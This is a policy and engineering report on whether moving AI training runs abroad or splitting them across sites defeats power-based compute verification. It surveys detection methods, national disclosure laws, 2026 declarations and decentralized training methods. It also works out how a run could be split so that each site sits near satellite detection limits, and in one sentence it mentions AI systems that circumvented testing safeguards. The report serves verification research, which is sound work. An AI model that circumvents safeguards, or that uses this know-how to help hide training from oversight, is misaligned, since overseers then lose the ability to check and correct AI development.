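# Moving AI training runs to countries outside power-monitoring regimes

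## Background: what electricity reveals about AI training, and what moving a run changes

Power-based verification uses evidence about electricity to check what AI computing exists. The evidence can be the amount of power a site consumes, or its visible substations, generators and cooling equipment. Researchers have proposed it as one way for governments to enforce limits on AI development and check that other governments keep to theirs. Its weakness is that laws requiring data centers to report their electricity use generally don't apply abroad, so a developer can train its model in a country that has no such law, publishes no data about its grid and belongs to no international agreement on AI.

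### What a training run is

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training is the process that sets the weights. To train a language model, a computer takes a piece of text, guesses the next word, compares the guess with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the guess would have been better. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. The calculations are all additions and multiplications, which researchers count as FLOP (floating-point operations). A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces a model, and its size is measured in total FLOP.

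The computation used to train OpenAI's models grew from 1.8×10^19 FLOP for GPT-1 in 2018 to 2.1×10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023 and nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, according to Bhatia (2026) in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*. These figures are estimates, because the large AI companies do not publish the details of their training runs.

A training run of 5×10^26 FLOP is too large for a single chip. Nvidia's H100, which the field uses as a standard for comparison, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at full speed. A reasonable assumption for training is 40% of that, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, one H100 would need about 40,000 years to finish the run.

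So developers split the work over many thousands of chips. The chips all adjust the same weights, and they usually pool their corrections after each step before starting the next. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes hundreds or thousands of specialized chips, connected by very fast links, running for weeks or months through thousands or millions of updates. Fast links are easiest to provide over short distances, so the chips usually share a building or a campus, and a large run leaves what Shavit calls a large physical and logistical footprint.

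### How much electricity a run takes

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). That is 1.3 kilowatts per chip, nearly double the H100's 700-watt rating, because servers, networking and cooling need power too.

The rest is short arithmetic. Suppose a run needs *C* operations, and a developer has *N* chips that each draw *p* watts and perform *r* operations per second at utilization *u*. The duration *T* and the energy *E* are then

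$$T = \frac{C}{N u r}, \qquad E = N p T = \frac{C p}{u r}.$$

For 5×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization, the run takes 1.25×10^7 seconds, or about 145 days, and consumes about 450 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

The second formula does not depend on the number of chips. A developer with 10,000 H100s would need only 13 MW, but the run would take four years and use the same 450 GWh. Better chips and training methods that need fewer operations reduce the energy, but so far neither has kept up with demand. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and according to Bhatia the energy for the largest runs is still doubling every year. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so a site needs cooling equipment on the same scale as its power supply.

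The worked example is now a little behind the frontier. It uses as many operations as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest run the group knew of before GPT-6 Astra. Astra took roughly twice as many. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. Those chips are newer and faster than the H100, and Nvidia's chief executive says 400,000 are to follow.

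The largest sites have far more power capacity than one such run needs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware alone, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site with 824 MW. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, so the 450 GWh in the example would supply the city for just over three weeks.

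Because chips differ, a site's computing power is commonly stated in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100. Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus campus to reach one million H100-equivalents in October 2026. At the same 40% utilization, a site of that size could finish the example run in about two weeks.

A site's power demand puts an upper limit on how much training it could be doing, but some of that power may go to other work. Epoch AI points out that a large site can serve many customers and workloads at once. Epoch AI's capacity figures also describe how much power a site can draw, which may be more than it actually draws.

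A heavy electrical load isn't necessarily AI, either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes computing's load in utility records as high, continuous and flat, day and night. Bitcoin mines look much the same, and so do telecom hubs and some factories. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. Electricity records can still narrow down which sites could be training AI. The paper cites a 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and a government could work through a list of that length.

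### Finding, sizing, identifying, responding

A government that wants to stop or limit a training run in another country has to find the site, estimate its capacity, determine what it is computing, and then respond. Discussions of power monitoring often treat these four tasks as one, but moving a run abroad affects some of them much more than others.

Inspectors can find large sites without the host's help, because satellite images show cooling plant and substations at sites down to roughly 10 MW. Utility records would make the search easier, since an inspector could ask for every customer above a given load. A power-monitoring regime would provide this information through laws or agreements that require data centers or utilities to report their electricity use to an authority.

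The literature is divided on whether anyone can get power data without such a regime. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classifies energy monitoring as one of the national technical means, which are satellites and other methods that a state can use to check another without its cooperation. The monitoring would use grid data obtained by spies, or devices that measure activity on the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten list utility cooperation as a requirement. The two classifications are compatible, since espionage sometimes works, but the second is safer to plan around because a treaty cannot guarantee that anyone will obtain the right utility's data through spying.

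Outsiders can also estimate a site's capacity, but with a wide margin of error. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Where it knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies them by the power each server draws. Otherwise it infers the power from the visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable. Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its estimates for computing hardware fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 130 MW, that means a range of about 93 to 182 MW, with about one estimate in five falling outside its range. Metered consumption would be much better because it records what the site used. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting measured energy into an approximate number of FLOP, though they warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

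Distance most impairs a monitor's ability to tell what a data center's chips are computing. The site may be training a new model or answering questions from the users of an existing one (inference), and the two look alike from the air. In training, though, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results together, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that a meter on the facility's supply can detect this pattern. On simulated data, with an operator who was not trying to hide, the method caught at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false alarm rate.

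The result is encouraging for verification in general but nearly useless against a relocated run, because someone has to install the meter. Ordinary utility records can't replace it, since hourly or monthly totals average out the once-a-second cycle. Scher and Thiergart had earlier judged that classifying workloads by power draw would likely be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the inspector. The newer work suggests they were somewhat too pessimistic, although nobody has yet repeated the test with power traces from a real large facility. Even a perfect meter would not show what a model is for, because, as Shavit observes, harmful and useful models need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

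The response to a detected training run depends on who has leverage over whom, which no measurement can establish. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what should follow. This is a serious omission for a run abroad, because the government that detects the site usually has no authority where it is located.

### Where the proposal came from

Compute verification has never relied mainly on power monitoring. Shavit's 2023 scheme, one of the earliest detailed designs, relies on the chips. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, inspectors later compare a sample of the snapshots with the developer's training records, and chip-producing countries track sales so that nobody can build up an uncounted stock. The mechanism does not use electricity data, but later authors could still use the paper's observation that large runs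 are physically conspicuous.

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed energy monitoring as a separate method, one of ten. As a precedent, they cited economists who had compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and concluded that the official growth figures might be too high. They also noted that operators could evade monitoring by disguising a data center as some other heavy user of power or splitting it into smaller ones.

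Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should mainly track chips rather than count on detecting secret data centers. Chips come from a narrow supply chain that governments can watch, while secret data centers may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading a run over several locations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the same concern about decentralized training and proposes looking for hidden clusters through inspections, suppliers' documents, and open sources such as news reports and social media.

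By July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten could compare eight detailed proposals. Five include power monitoring and six include satellite surveillance, always alongside other measures. They conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as the computing needed for a dangerous model shrinks, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. They do not consider large, visible sites in countries that have not joined any agreement.

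### What relocation changes

Relocation here means conducting a large training run in a host state (the country where the data center is located) that is outside any power-monitoring regime. It can happen in three ways.

If the developer builds abroad, it owns the site and the chips, and its home state (the country where it is based) can in principle order it to report how much electricity the site uses.

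An AI developer can also rent capacity abroad. Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 as the owner of the Stargate UAE site and OpenAI as its user. In such an arrangement, the landlord would normally deal with the utility, and the tenant's home state has authority only over the tenant.

A company from the host state can also train its own model. Strictly speaking, no training run has moved in this case, but large models are now coming from a new place. No foreign government has authority over the developer. The remaining means of outside influence belongs to the supplier states, whose firms make AI chips or chip-making tools and which can refuse to license their export.

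Countries other than the United States and China have little AI computing capacity, but a single training run does not need much of it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. Epoch AI projected that one campus in Malaysia, DayOne Nusajaya, would reach 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, nearly five times the capacity in the worked example.

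Whether a training run is subject to the law and whether it can be detected are separate questions, though people who worry about relocation sometimes treat them as one. Epoch AI can publish a projected capacity and a date for Stargate UAE whatever Emirati law requires of the operator, because the site is enormous and its owners have talked about it. A small undeclared cluster in a country with strict reporting rules may go unnoticed even though the law fully applies to it. A developer that moves abroad no longer has to report and probably avoids on-site power metering, but it still needs the 130 MW and has to get rid of the heat.

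Most verification proposals assume some form of monitoring coalition, a group of states that agree to declare and check large AI computing sites. No coalition with binding duties is known to exist yet, and if one forms, some states will probably stay out as holdouts. To monitor a holdout, a coalition could use satellites, public records, control over chip exports and whatever authority its members keep over their own companies, but it would not have the utility's records. Are those tools enough to make power-based verification worthwhile despite gaps in membership?

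## Legal texts: which countries require data centers to disclose their power use

Legislators wrote today's disclosure laws to help plan electricity grids and save energy. Some of these laws require data centers to report figures that would be useful for verifying AI agreements, but usually only the host government sees those figures, and they don't show which sites are training models.

### The European Union

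The European Union has the most detailed scheme. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires member states to make data centers disclose their energy performance, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out what operators must report. The requirement starts at 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, roughly the power demand of 400 H100s. Any site that could carry out a large training run is far above that threshold.

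Operators report once a year to a European database, with a separate entry for each data center on a shared campus. For each one, they give the owner, the operator, and the location down to the local administrative unit. They also report how much energy entered the site, how much of it came from backup generators, and how much reached the computing equipment. Operators must keep a record of their meters and measuring points for at least ten years, so an inspector with the right to see it could check how they calculated a total.

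However, the reports are annual, and each is due by 15 May of the following year. If the 145-day run in the worked example had begun on 1 January 2026, it would have ended in late May, and its electricity use would reach the database by May 2027 as part of an annual total. The reported total for a 130 MW site at constant full load would be about 1,140 GWh a year, whatever its chips were computing.

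Operators also report computing capacity, but the form has no field for the number or type of AI chips. The capacity figure is a benchmark score for servers, which operators can take from tables organized by the part numbers of ordinary processors (CPUs).

The database publishes only totals and averages for each member state and for the EU. Its top size category covers everything above 10 MW, so a 12 MW site falls into the same group as a 1,000 MW one. The Commission can read every entry, but the regulation gives each member state access only to entries from its own territory. Both must keep site-level figures confidential.

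The directive does require operators to publish information about their own sites, except for trade secrets and other confidential material. A draft label would make sites easier to identify. It would include the data center's name, type, operator and location, and grade its water use from A to G (European Commission, 2026, draft annexes). The accompanying draft regulation, which describes the 2024 rules as a first step toward a common rating scheme, is about efficiency (European Commission, 2026). Efficiency grades are based on ratios, such as total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computers, so a 1 MW site can score the same as a 1,000 MW one.

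### The United States

Federal data collection in the United States was still voluntary in spring 2026. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It planned to ask each company about the electricity consumption, energy sources and servers of at least one site in the region, so a company with ten sites there could report on only one (EIA, *EIA launches pilot survey on energy use at data centers*, 2026).

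In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Department of Energy (2026) explained that the pilots' clearance requires participation to be voluntary. Warren and Senator Josh Hawley had asked for a compulsory annual survey, and on 15 April Warren's office announced in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) that the EIA was planning its first such survey. The senators want the survey so they can hold companies to their promises about utility costs, but it would also be a big improvement for anyone trying to count AI computing in the United States. The pilots, however, cover only American regions and not the foreign sites of American companies.

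Texas Senate Bill 6 requires the state's utility commission to write standards for connecting large new loads to the grid, with a threshold of 75 MW unless the commission finds a lower one necessary. Customers requesting a connection must tell the utility whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw this one. They may withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details, and the commission must restrict what utilities do with the information.

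The law is meant to keep grid companies from believing every request and building lines that nobody uses. *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the draft rule that the commission voted to publish in March 2026, gives the same purpose. The rule would protect against stranded transmission lines and improve planning by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. The 75 MW threshold is rather high for verification, because a site that size could power about 58,000 H100s, enough to finish the example run in a little over eight months.

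### China and the likely host states

In much of Asia, general energy-conservation laws cover data centers because they use large amounts of energy. China's Energy Conservation Law requires organizations that use more than 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year to report their energy use annually to the authorities. Based on the heat content of electricity, that threshold is about 81 GWh a year, or a steady load of about 9 MW. The site in the worked example would use about 14 times as much.

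Malaysia's threshold is far lower. Its Energy Efficiency and Conservation Act 2024 covers consumers that use at least 21,600 gigajoules in twelve months, equal to 6 GWh or a steady load of about 0.7 MW. They must appoint an energy manager and report to the national Energy Commission. Kazakhstan keeps a State Energy Register for organizations that use 1,500 tonnes of coal equivalent or more a year, equal to about 1.4 MW of steady load. Indonesia's 2023 regulation on energy conservation requires energy management and reporting for commercial buildings that use at least 500 tonnes of oil equivalent a year and for industrial users that use at least 4,000 tonnes. A data center's category may be debatable, but a large AI site exceeds both thresholds.

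The United Arab Emirates' 2024 federal climate law requires businesses, including those in free zones, to measure and report their greenhouse gas emissions. Emissions are a poor measure of power use, because the same consumption produces very different emissions depending on whether the power comes from gas, nuclear or solar plants, and the UAE has all three.

It remains unclear whether Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Uzbekistan require data centers to report their power consumption to anyone except the utility that bills them. Such rules may exist, but the uncertainty may matter less than it seems. The state owns or controls the main electricity suppliers in all three countries, so each government could probably find out what a large site uses even if no law requires a report.

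| Jurisdiction | Who reports, and from what size | What they report | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Operators, from 500 kW of installed computing equipment | Yearly energy use, location, operator, water, server capacity | European database, open to the Commission and the host member state | Mainly national and EU totals and averages |
| United States (federal) | Companies in three pilot regions, voluntarily; compulsory survey planned | Electricity use, energy sources, site and server details | EIA | Unclear for the planned survey |
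| Texas | Large new customers, generally from 75 MW | Similar connection requests elsewhere in the state | The connecting utility | Little; the law limits sharing |
| China | Organizations above 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year | Yearly energy use | Energy-conservation authorities | Unclear |
| Malaysia | Consumers from 21,600 gigajoules a year | Energy use and efficiency | Energy Commission | Unclear |
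| Kazakhstan | Organizations from 1,500 tonnes of coal equivalent a year | Yearly energy use | State Energy Register | Unclear |
| Indonesia | Commercial buildings from 500 tonnes of oil equivalent a year, industry from 4,000 | Energy management and use | Government | Unclear |
| United Arab Emirates | Businesses that emit greenhouse gases | Emissions | Government | Unclear |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Uzbekistan | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

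### Why energy reports don't reveal training

A government could receive every report in this table and still not know which sites had trained a model. Energy regulators have no reason to ask, because they need to know how much power a customer will draw and how much of it the customer wastes, and the difference between training and inference doesn't matter for either purpose.

International standards have the same limitation. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* that the main set of efficiency measures for data centers, the ISO/IEC 30134 series, does not separate AI from other computing. A working group of the engineering association IEEE is developing a standard that would measure AI training and inference separately from other computing and from each other. If regulators adopted it, the annual forms could include a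 line for training energy. Tanner and colleagues find that technology companies currently face few if any requirements to disclose consistently and verifiably how much energy they use to train their models.

Voluntary reporting has produced more description than data. The G7's Hiroshima process asks AI companies to describe how they manage risks, and 18 of the first 20 responses mentioned energy or the environment. But companies choose their own metrics, so readers can't add up or compare the answers.

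### Duties that follow the model

A developer can avoid rules that apply to particular data centers by using one they don't cover. The EU AI Act is harder to avoid because it applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks. A company from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it offers such a model there.

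The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is capable enough to pose a systemic risk, which brings extra duties on safety testing, incident reporting and security. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. GPT-4 used twice that much compute, and the worked example would use 50 times as much. Developers reserve chips long before they use them, so they normally know in advance that a run will cross the threshold, and the notice can be due before training ends.

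The EU AI Act requires developers to record in their technical documentation the computation used in training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and to give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request. Tanner and colleagues call the Act a notable exception, since most frameworks lack enforceable requirements. They add that developers are also asked for the energy used in training under the voluntary code that accompanies the Act.

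If the energy figure came from a meter, a verifier could use it to check the declared computation. But a developer that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources, and comparing the two numbers then reveals only the developer's assumptions about its chips. The Act also doesn't require the documentation to include the data center's location, so the AI Office could learn that a run used 450 GWh without learning which country supplied the electricity.

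The bigger limitation is that the Act's reach depends on the European market. A company that sells its model only elsewhere, or keeps it for internal use, may have no obligations to the Commission. The Act also excludes AI systems meant exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It therefore covers commercial developers that relocate to save money or get power sooner, since most of them will want European customers. It does much less about a state-backed project in a holdout country, the case that most worries people who design AI treaties.

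### What states have promised each other

Governments issued several declarations on AI in the autumn of 2026. One of them might eventually lead to a monitoring coalition, but so far they provide little basis for one.

The wording of the Paris Call of 9 November comes closest to a disclosure requirement. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas where signatories want quick results. The commitments cover common methods for evaluating models, published findings, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The full version, published by the Government of the Netherlands as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains no duty to declare data centers, count chips or report electricity use.

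The Paris Call's one promise that bears on relocated training is that developers will have mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training. The promise applies wherever a company trains, so it would cover an OpenAI run in Abu Dhabi as much as one in Texas. But the Call doesn't require the company to tell anyone else about the run. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the Call lacks enforcement.

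The Dutch government's list has nine states and nine companies. Bahrain is the only Gulf state on it. The list does not include the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Indonesia, the United States or China.

An earlier and larger group asked for more. In September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warned of AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the call, which proposes mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mandatory testing would give such a body a reason to care about undeclared training, since nobody can test a model without knowing that it exists. The leaders haven't created the body.

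After a summit in Washington in September, the American and Chinese governments, whose countries have most of the world's AI computing, both announced a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, with a meeting due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A hotline can help after an incident, but monitoring requires routine information about sites before anything goes wrong, and neither government has announced an exchange of that kind.

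The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November matters more for the Gulf because the UAE and Qatar signed it, along with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. It came out of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) describes a plan to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, including energy networks, through five working groups. The article does not mention monitoring of power or computing.

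The declaration could even make a government less willing to share a data center's electricity records with an international inspector. It names the unauthorized exposure of data flowing through critical infrastructure as a harm, and a government might treat the records as sensitive for that reason. On the other hand, the signatories have agreed to work together on the security of AI supply chains, and one of the working groups deals with security and resilience. The United States would therefore already have a forum if it wanted to negotiate site declarations with the UAE and Qatar.

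On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Those methods could include monitoring power or compute, but he was making a request, and member states have yet to negotiate a text.

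Participants in Barbados also proposed regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. If governments build these pools, more countries will host AI computing, and a future agreement will need more members to cover it.

### Where the border runs today

Suppose a developer moves a training run from Texas to the Malaysian state of Johor. Texas's disclosure rule covers connection requests, while large consumers in Johor report their energy use to a national regulator, so on paper the run has moved into a power-monitoring regime. A run moved from Ireland to Abu Dhabi leaves one. The European Commission no longer receives the operator's name, the location and a metered annual total for that run's data center, but the Irish public loses almost no information, because it could see little more than national figures. In both cases, a developer that later sells the model in Europe has the same documentation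 duties to the AI Office as before.

"Outside the regime" is therefore a poor description of most of the countries it is used for. The clearer distinction is between the host government, which can usually find out how much power a large site uses, and other governments, which usually can't. This distinction applies in Germany as well as Qatar. The EU is a partial exception, since the Commission holds comparable site-level figures from all the member states, but it is not allowed to pass them on.

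Persuading a holdout country to pass a reporting law would therefore solve only part of a monitoring coalition's problem. The country would also have to share what it knows with the coalition soon enough to be useful, and the coalition would need some way to check it. None of the commitments that governments made in the autumn of 2026 requires even the signatories to share information in this way.

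## Engineering calculations: how much distance slows a training run

Moving a whole training run abroad barely slows it, because the chips that need to exchange data constantly all move together. Distance becomes a serious problem when a developer splits one run between distant sites, though recent training methods have made splitting a run much easier.

### One site, supervised from another continent

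Inside a data center, a message between chips takes microseconds. Large-scale training usually requires single-digit microseconds of delay and hundreds of gigabits per second, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper about training models over the internet. The slowest messages matter most because the other chips have to wait for them. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026), which describes the network in OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters, finds that these late messages dominate performance at very large scale.

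None of that traffic needs to leave the building. Engineers in another country send commands, read error logs and watch the progress of the run. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip over 11,000 km, roughly the distance from New York to Abu Dhabi, takes at least

$$\frac{2 \times 11{,}000\ \text{km}}{200{,}000\ \text{km/s}} = 0.11\ \text{seconds}.$$

Real connections are slower than the theoretical minimum because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds, twice the minimum, between data centers about 1,000 km apart in Chicago and Virginia. At the same ratio, a round trip to Abu Dhabi would take nearly a quarter of a second. An engineer might notice that lag while typing, but it wouldn't slow the chips.

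The same delay between chips would make training impractically slow. When a model is too big for one chip, developers divide each layer's calculations among several, and those chips have to combine their results before the next layer can start. If one training step involved 300 such exchanges in sequence, a 0.11-second delay in each would add 33 seconds to a step that normally takes about one second.

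### Getting the data there and the model back

The developer also has to move very large files. The transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the connection's speed. A company can rent a connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) without building anything.

A checkpoint, a saved state from which a training run can resume, needs about 14 bytes per parameter (or weight), which comes to about 14 terabytes (TB) for a model with one trillion parameters. Two of those bytes hold the weight that the chips calculate with, four hold a more precise copy, and eight hold two running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide the size of its next adjustment. The finished model needs only the first two bytes per parameter, or 2 TB.

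| What moves | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights, one trillion parameters | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Full checkpoint of the same model | 14 TB | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |
| Text dataset of 30 trillion tokens | 120 TB | 27 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Dataset with images and video | 5,000 TB | 46 days | 4.6 days |

The third row assumes about four bytes of text per token (a word or piece of a word). Text is compact enough that a developer could send all the training text abroad over a weekend.

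At 10 Gbit/s, however, a five-petabyte (5,000 TB) dataset of images or video would take about a third as long to transfer as the 145-day run. The dataset would fit on 167 hard drives of 30 TB each. A drive that writes 250 megabytes per second takes about 33 hours to fill and about as long to unload, so copying all the drives in parallel and flying them over would take roughly a week. Chinese engineers have carried training data to Malaysia this way. At 100 Gbit/s, a network transfer would take about as long as copying and flying the drives.

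Most of these delays occur only once. The site can keep its frequent checkpoints on local storage, and the developer needs to send one home only occasionally.

### Splitting a run between sites

A developer that can't get enough power in one place can divide the run between two sites. The usual approach is data parallelism, in which each site trains a full copy of the model on different examples and the sites combine their updates after every step.

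For the trillion-parameter model, the corrections are about 2 TB per step. Sending them at 10 Gbit/s takes 27 minutes, so a one-second step would take about 1,600 times as long. The signal's travel time adds almost nothing to this delay, so the developer needs a connection with more bandwidth.

Estimates of the slowdown over a dedicated connection vary widely. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar et al., 2026) simulated the training of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, on 8,192 chips at two sites. With H100s and ordinary fiber, training took about 26 times as long when the sites were 1,000 km apart as when they were 300 meters apart. The researchers, who work for the optical fiber maker Corning, recommend distances of 10 to 100 km. Nvidia, however, actually trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips divided between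 two sites 1,000 km apart, at over 96% of the single-site speed.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the two groups organized communication. The simulated sites synchronize separately for each layer, so the delays add up. In Nvidia's test, each site combined the corrections from its own chips, then exchanged the results with the other sites in chunks. The chips kept calculating during the exchange, so most of the delay didn't hold up the run. The simulated 26-fold slowdown shows the risk of synchronizing carelessly, but Nvidia's measured result is better evidence of what a competent developer can achieve.

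Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* extends the calculation to a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of fiber. Each training step would take nearly five seconds because the run would process a very large batch of text. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and exchanging the corrections for a 72-trillion-parameter model would take about 220 milliseconds. Even if calculation stopped during this communication, training would take at most 5% longer.

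However, this design needs 6 million Gbit/s between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. A developer could lay that much fiber between sites in one country, but doing so between Texas and the Gulf is much less realistic. The trillion-parameter model needs far less capacity, but even a link with a tenth of MAREA's capacity would take 0.8 seconds to carry its corrections, which would nearly double a one-second step if the chips had to wait.

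Developers already have reasons unrelated to monitoring to split training runs across sites. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters with 100,000 or more accelerators are outgrowing single data centers. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), a vendor's announcement, describes two sites 83 km apart that operate as one cluster with a round-trip latency of 0.9 milliseconds. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large campus when they can get enough power, because each long connection adds a possible point of failure.

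### Exchanging updates less often

Low-communication methods change the training algorithm so that the sites rarely need to synchronize. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each of *M* sites starts from the same weights, θ_old, and trains its own copy for perhaps 100 or 500 steps without contacting the others. Site *m* then has slightly different weights, θ_m, and the sites calculate the average change:

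$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m\right).$$

A second algorithm uses Δ to update the shared weights, and every site starts again from the result. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send 500 times less data. Rounding each number to four bits reduces the data further, shrinking the trillion-parameter model's update to 0.5 TB. Sending that takes about seven minutes at 10 Gbit/s, while 500 one-second steps take just over eight. In theory, an ordinary rented connection would be enough, although nobody has published a run of that size trained this way.

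But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of their work. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same study, emphasizing that the methods improve as models get larger and sometimes beat ordinary training.

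The 2026 results support the optimists, at least for small models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each group of chips works at its own pace and sends updates to a central coordinator, which doesn't wait for the slow ones. With eight groups, models of up to nine billion parameters matched conventionally trained ones. Google's announcement of the method, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. It also reports that, in simulation, training across eight data centers required 0.84 Gbit/s with the new method and 198 Gbit/s with the old one.

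*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens using volunteers' machines and ordinary internet connections. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits. They saved the remainder and added it to later updates. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but did worse on some other tests. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and used different data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much efficiency the method lost.

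All these runs are tiny by frontier standards. Covenant-72B took roughly 5×10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute in the worked example. Epoch AI thinks decentralized projects could technically train frontier models but are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. This is reassuring about volunteer projects, but much less so about a company or government that already owns several data centers. Google's four-region test is a better guide to what such a developer could do, and its main limitation is that the model was small.

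If the 130 MW example run were split across eight sites, Epoch AI's penalty would raise its energy use from 450 GWh to 675 GWh. To finish in the same 145 days, each site would draw about 24 MW, or about 16 MW without the penalty. Both figures are above the roughly 10 MW that satellites can pick out. Inspectors would therefore have to find more sites, each smaller, and then do the harder job of working out that the sites belong to one run.

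### Reinforcement learning

The calculations so far concern pretraining, in which the model learns from existing text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely.

In reinforcement learning (RL), generating answers takes much of the computing and is easy to spread over long distances. A machine can work on a math problem independently of the others, as long as it has a recent copy of the weights. In asynchronous RL, that copy can be several updates out of date. According to Epoch AI, the 2025 run INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes to generate answers for a 32-billion-parameter model, and generation took four times as much compute as training.

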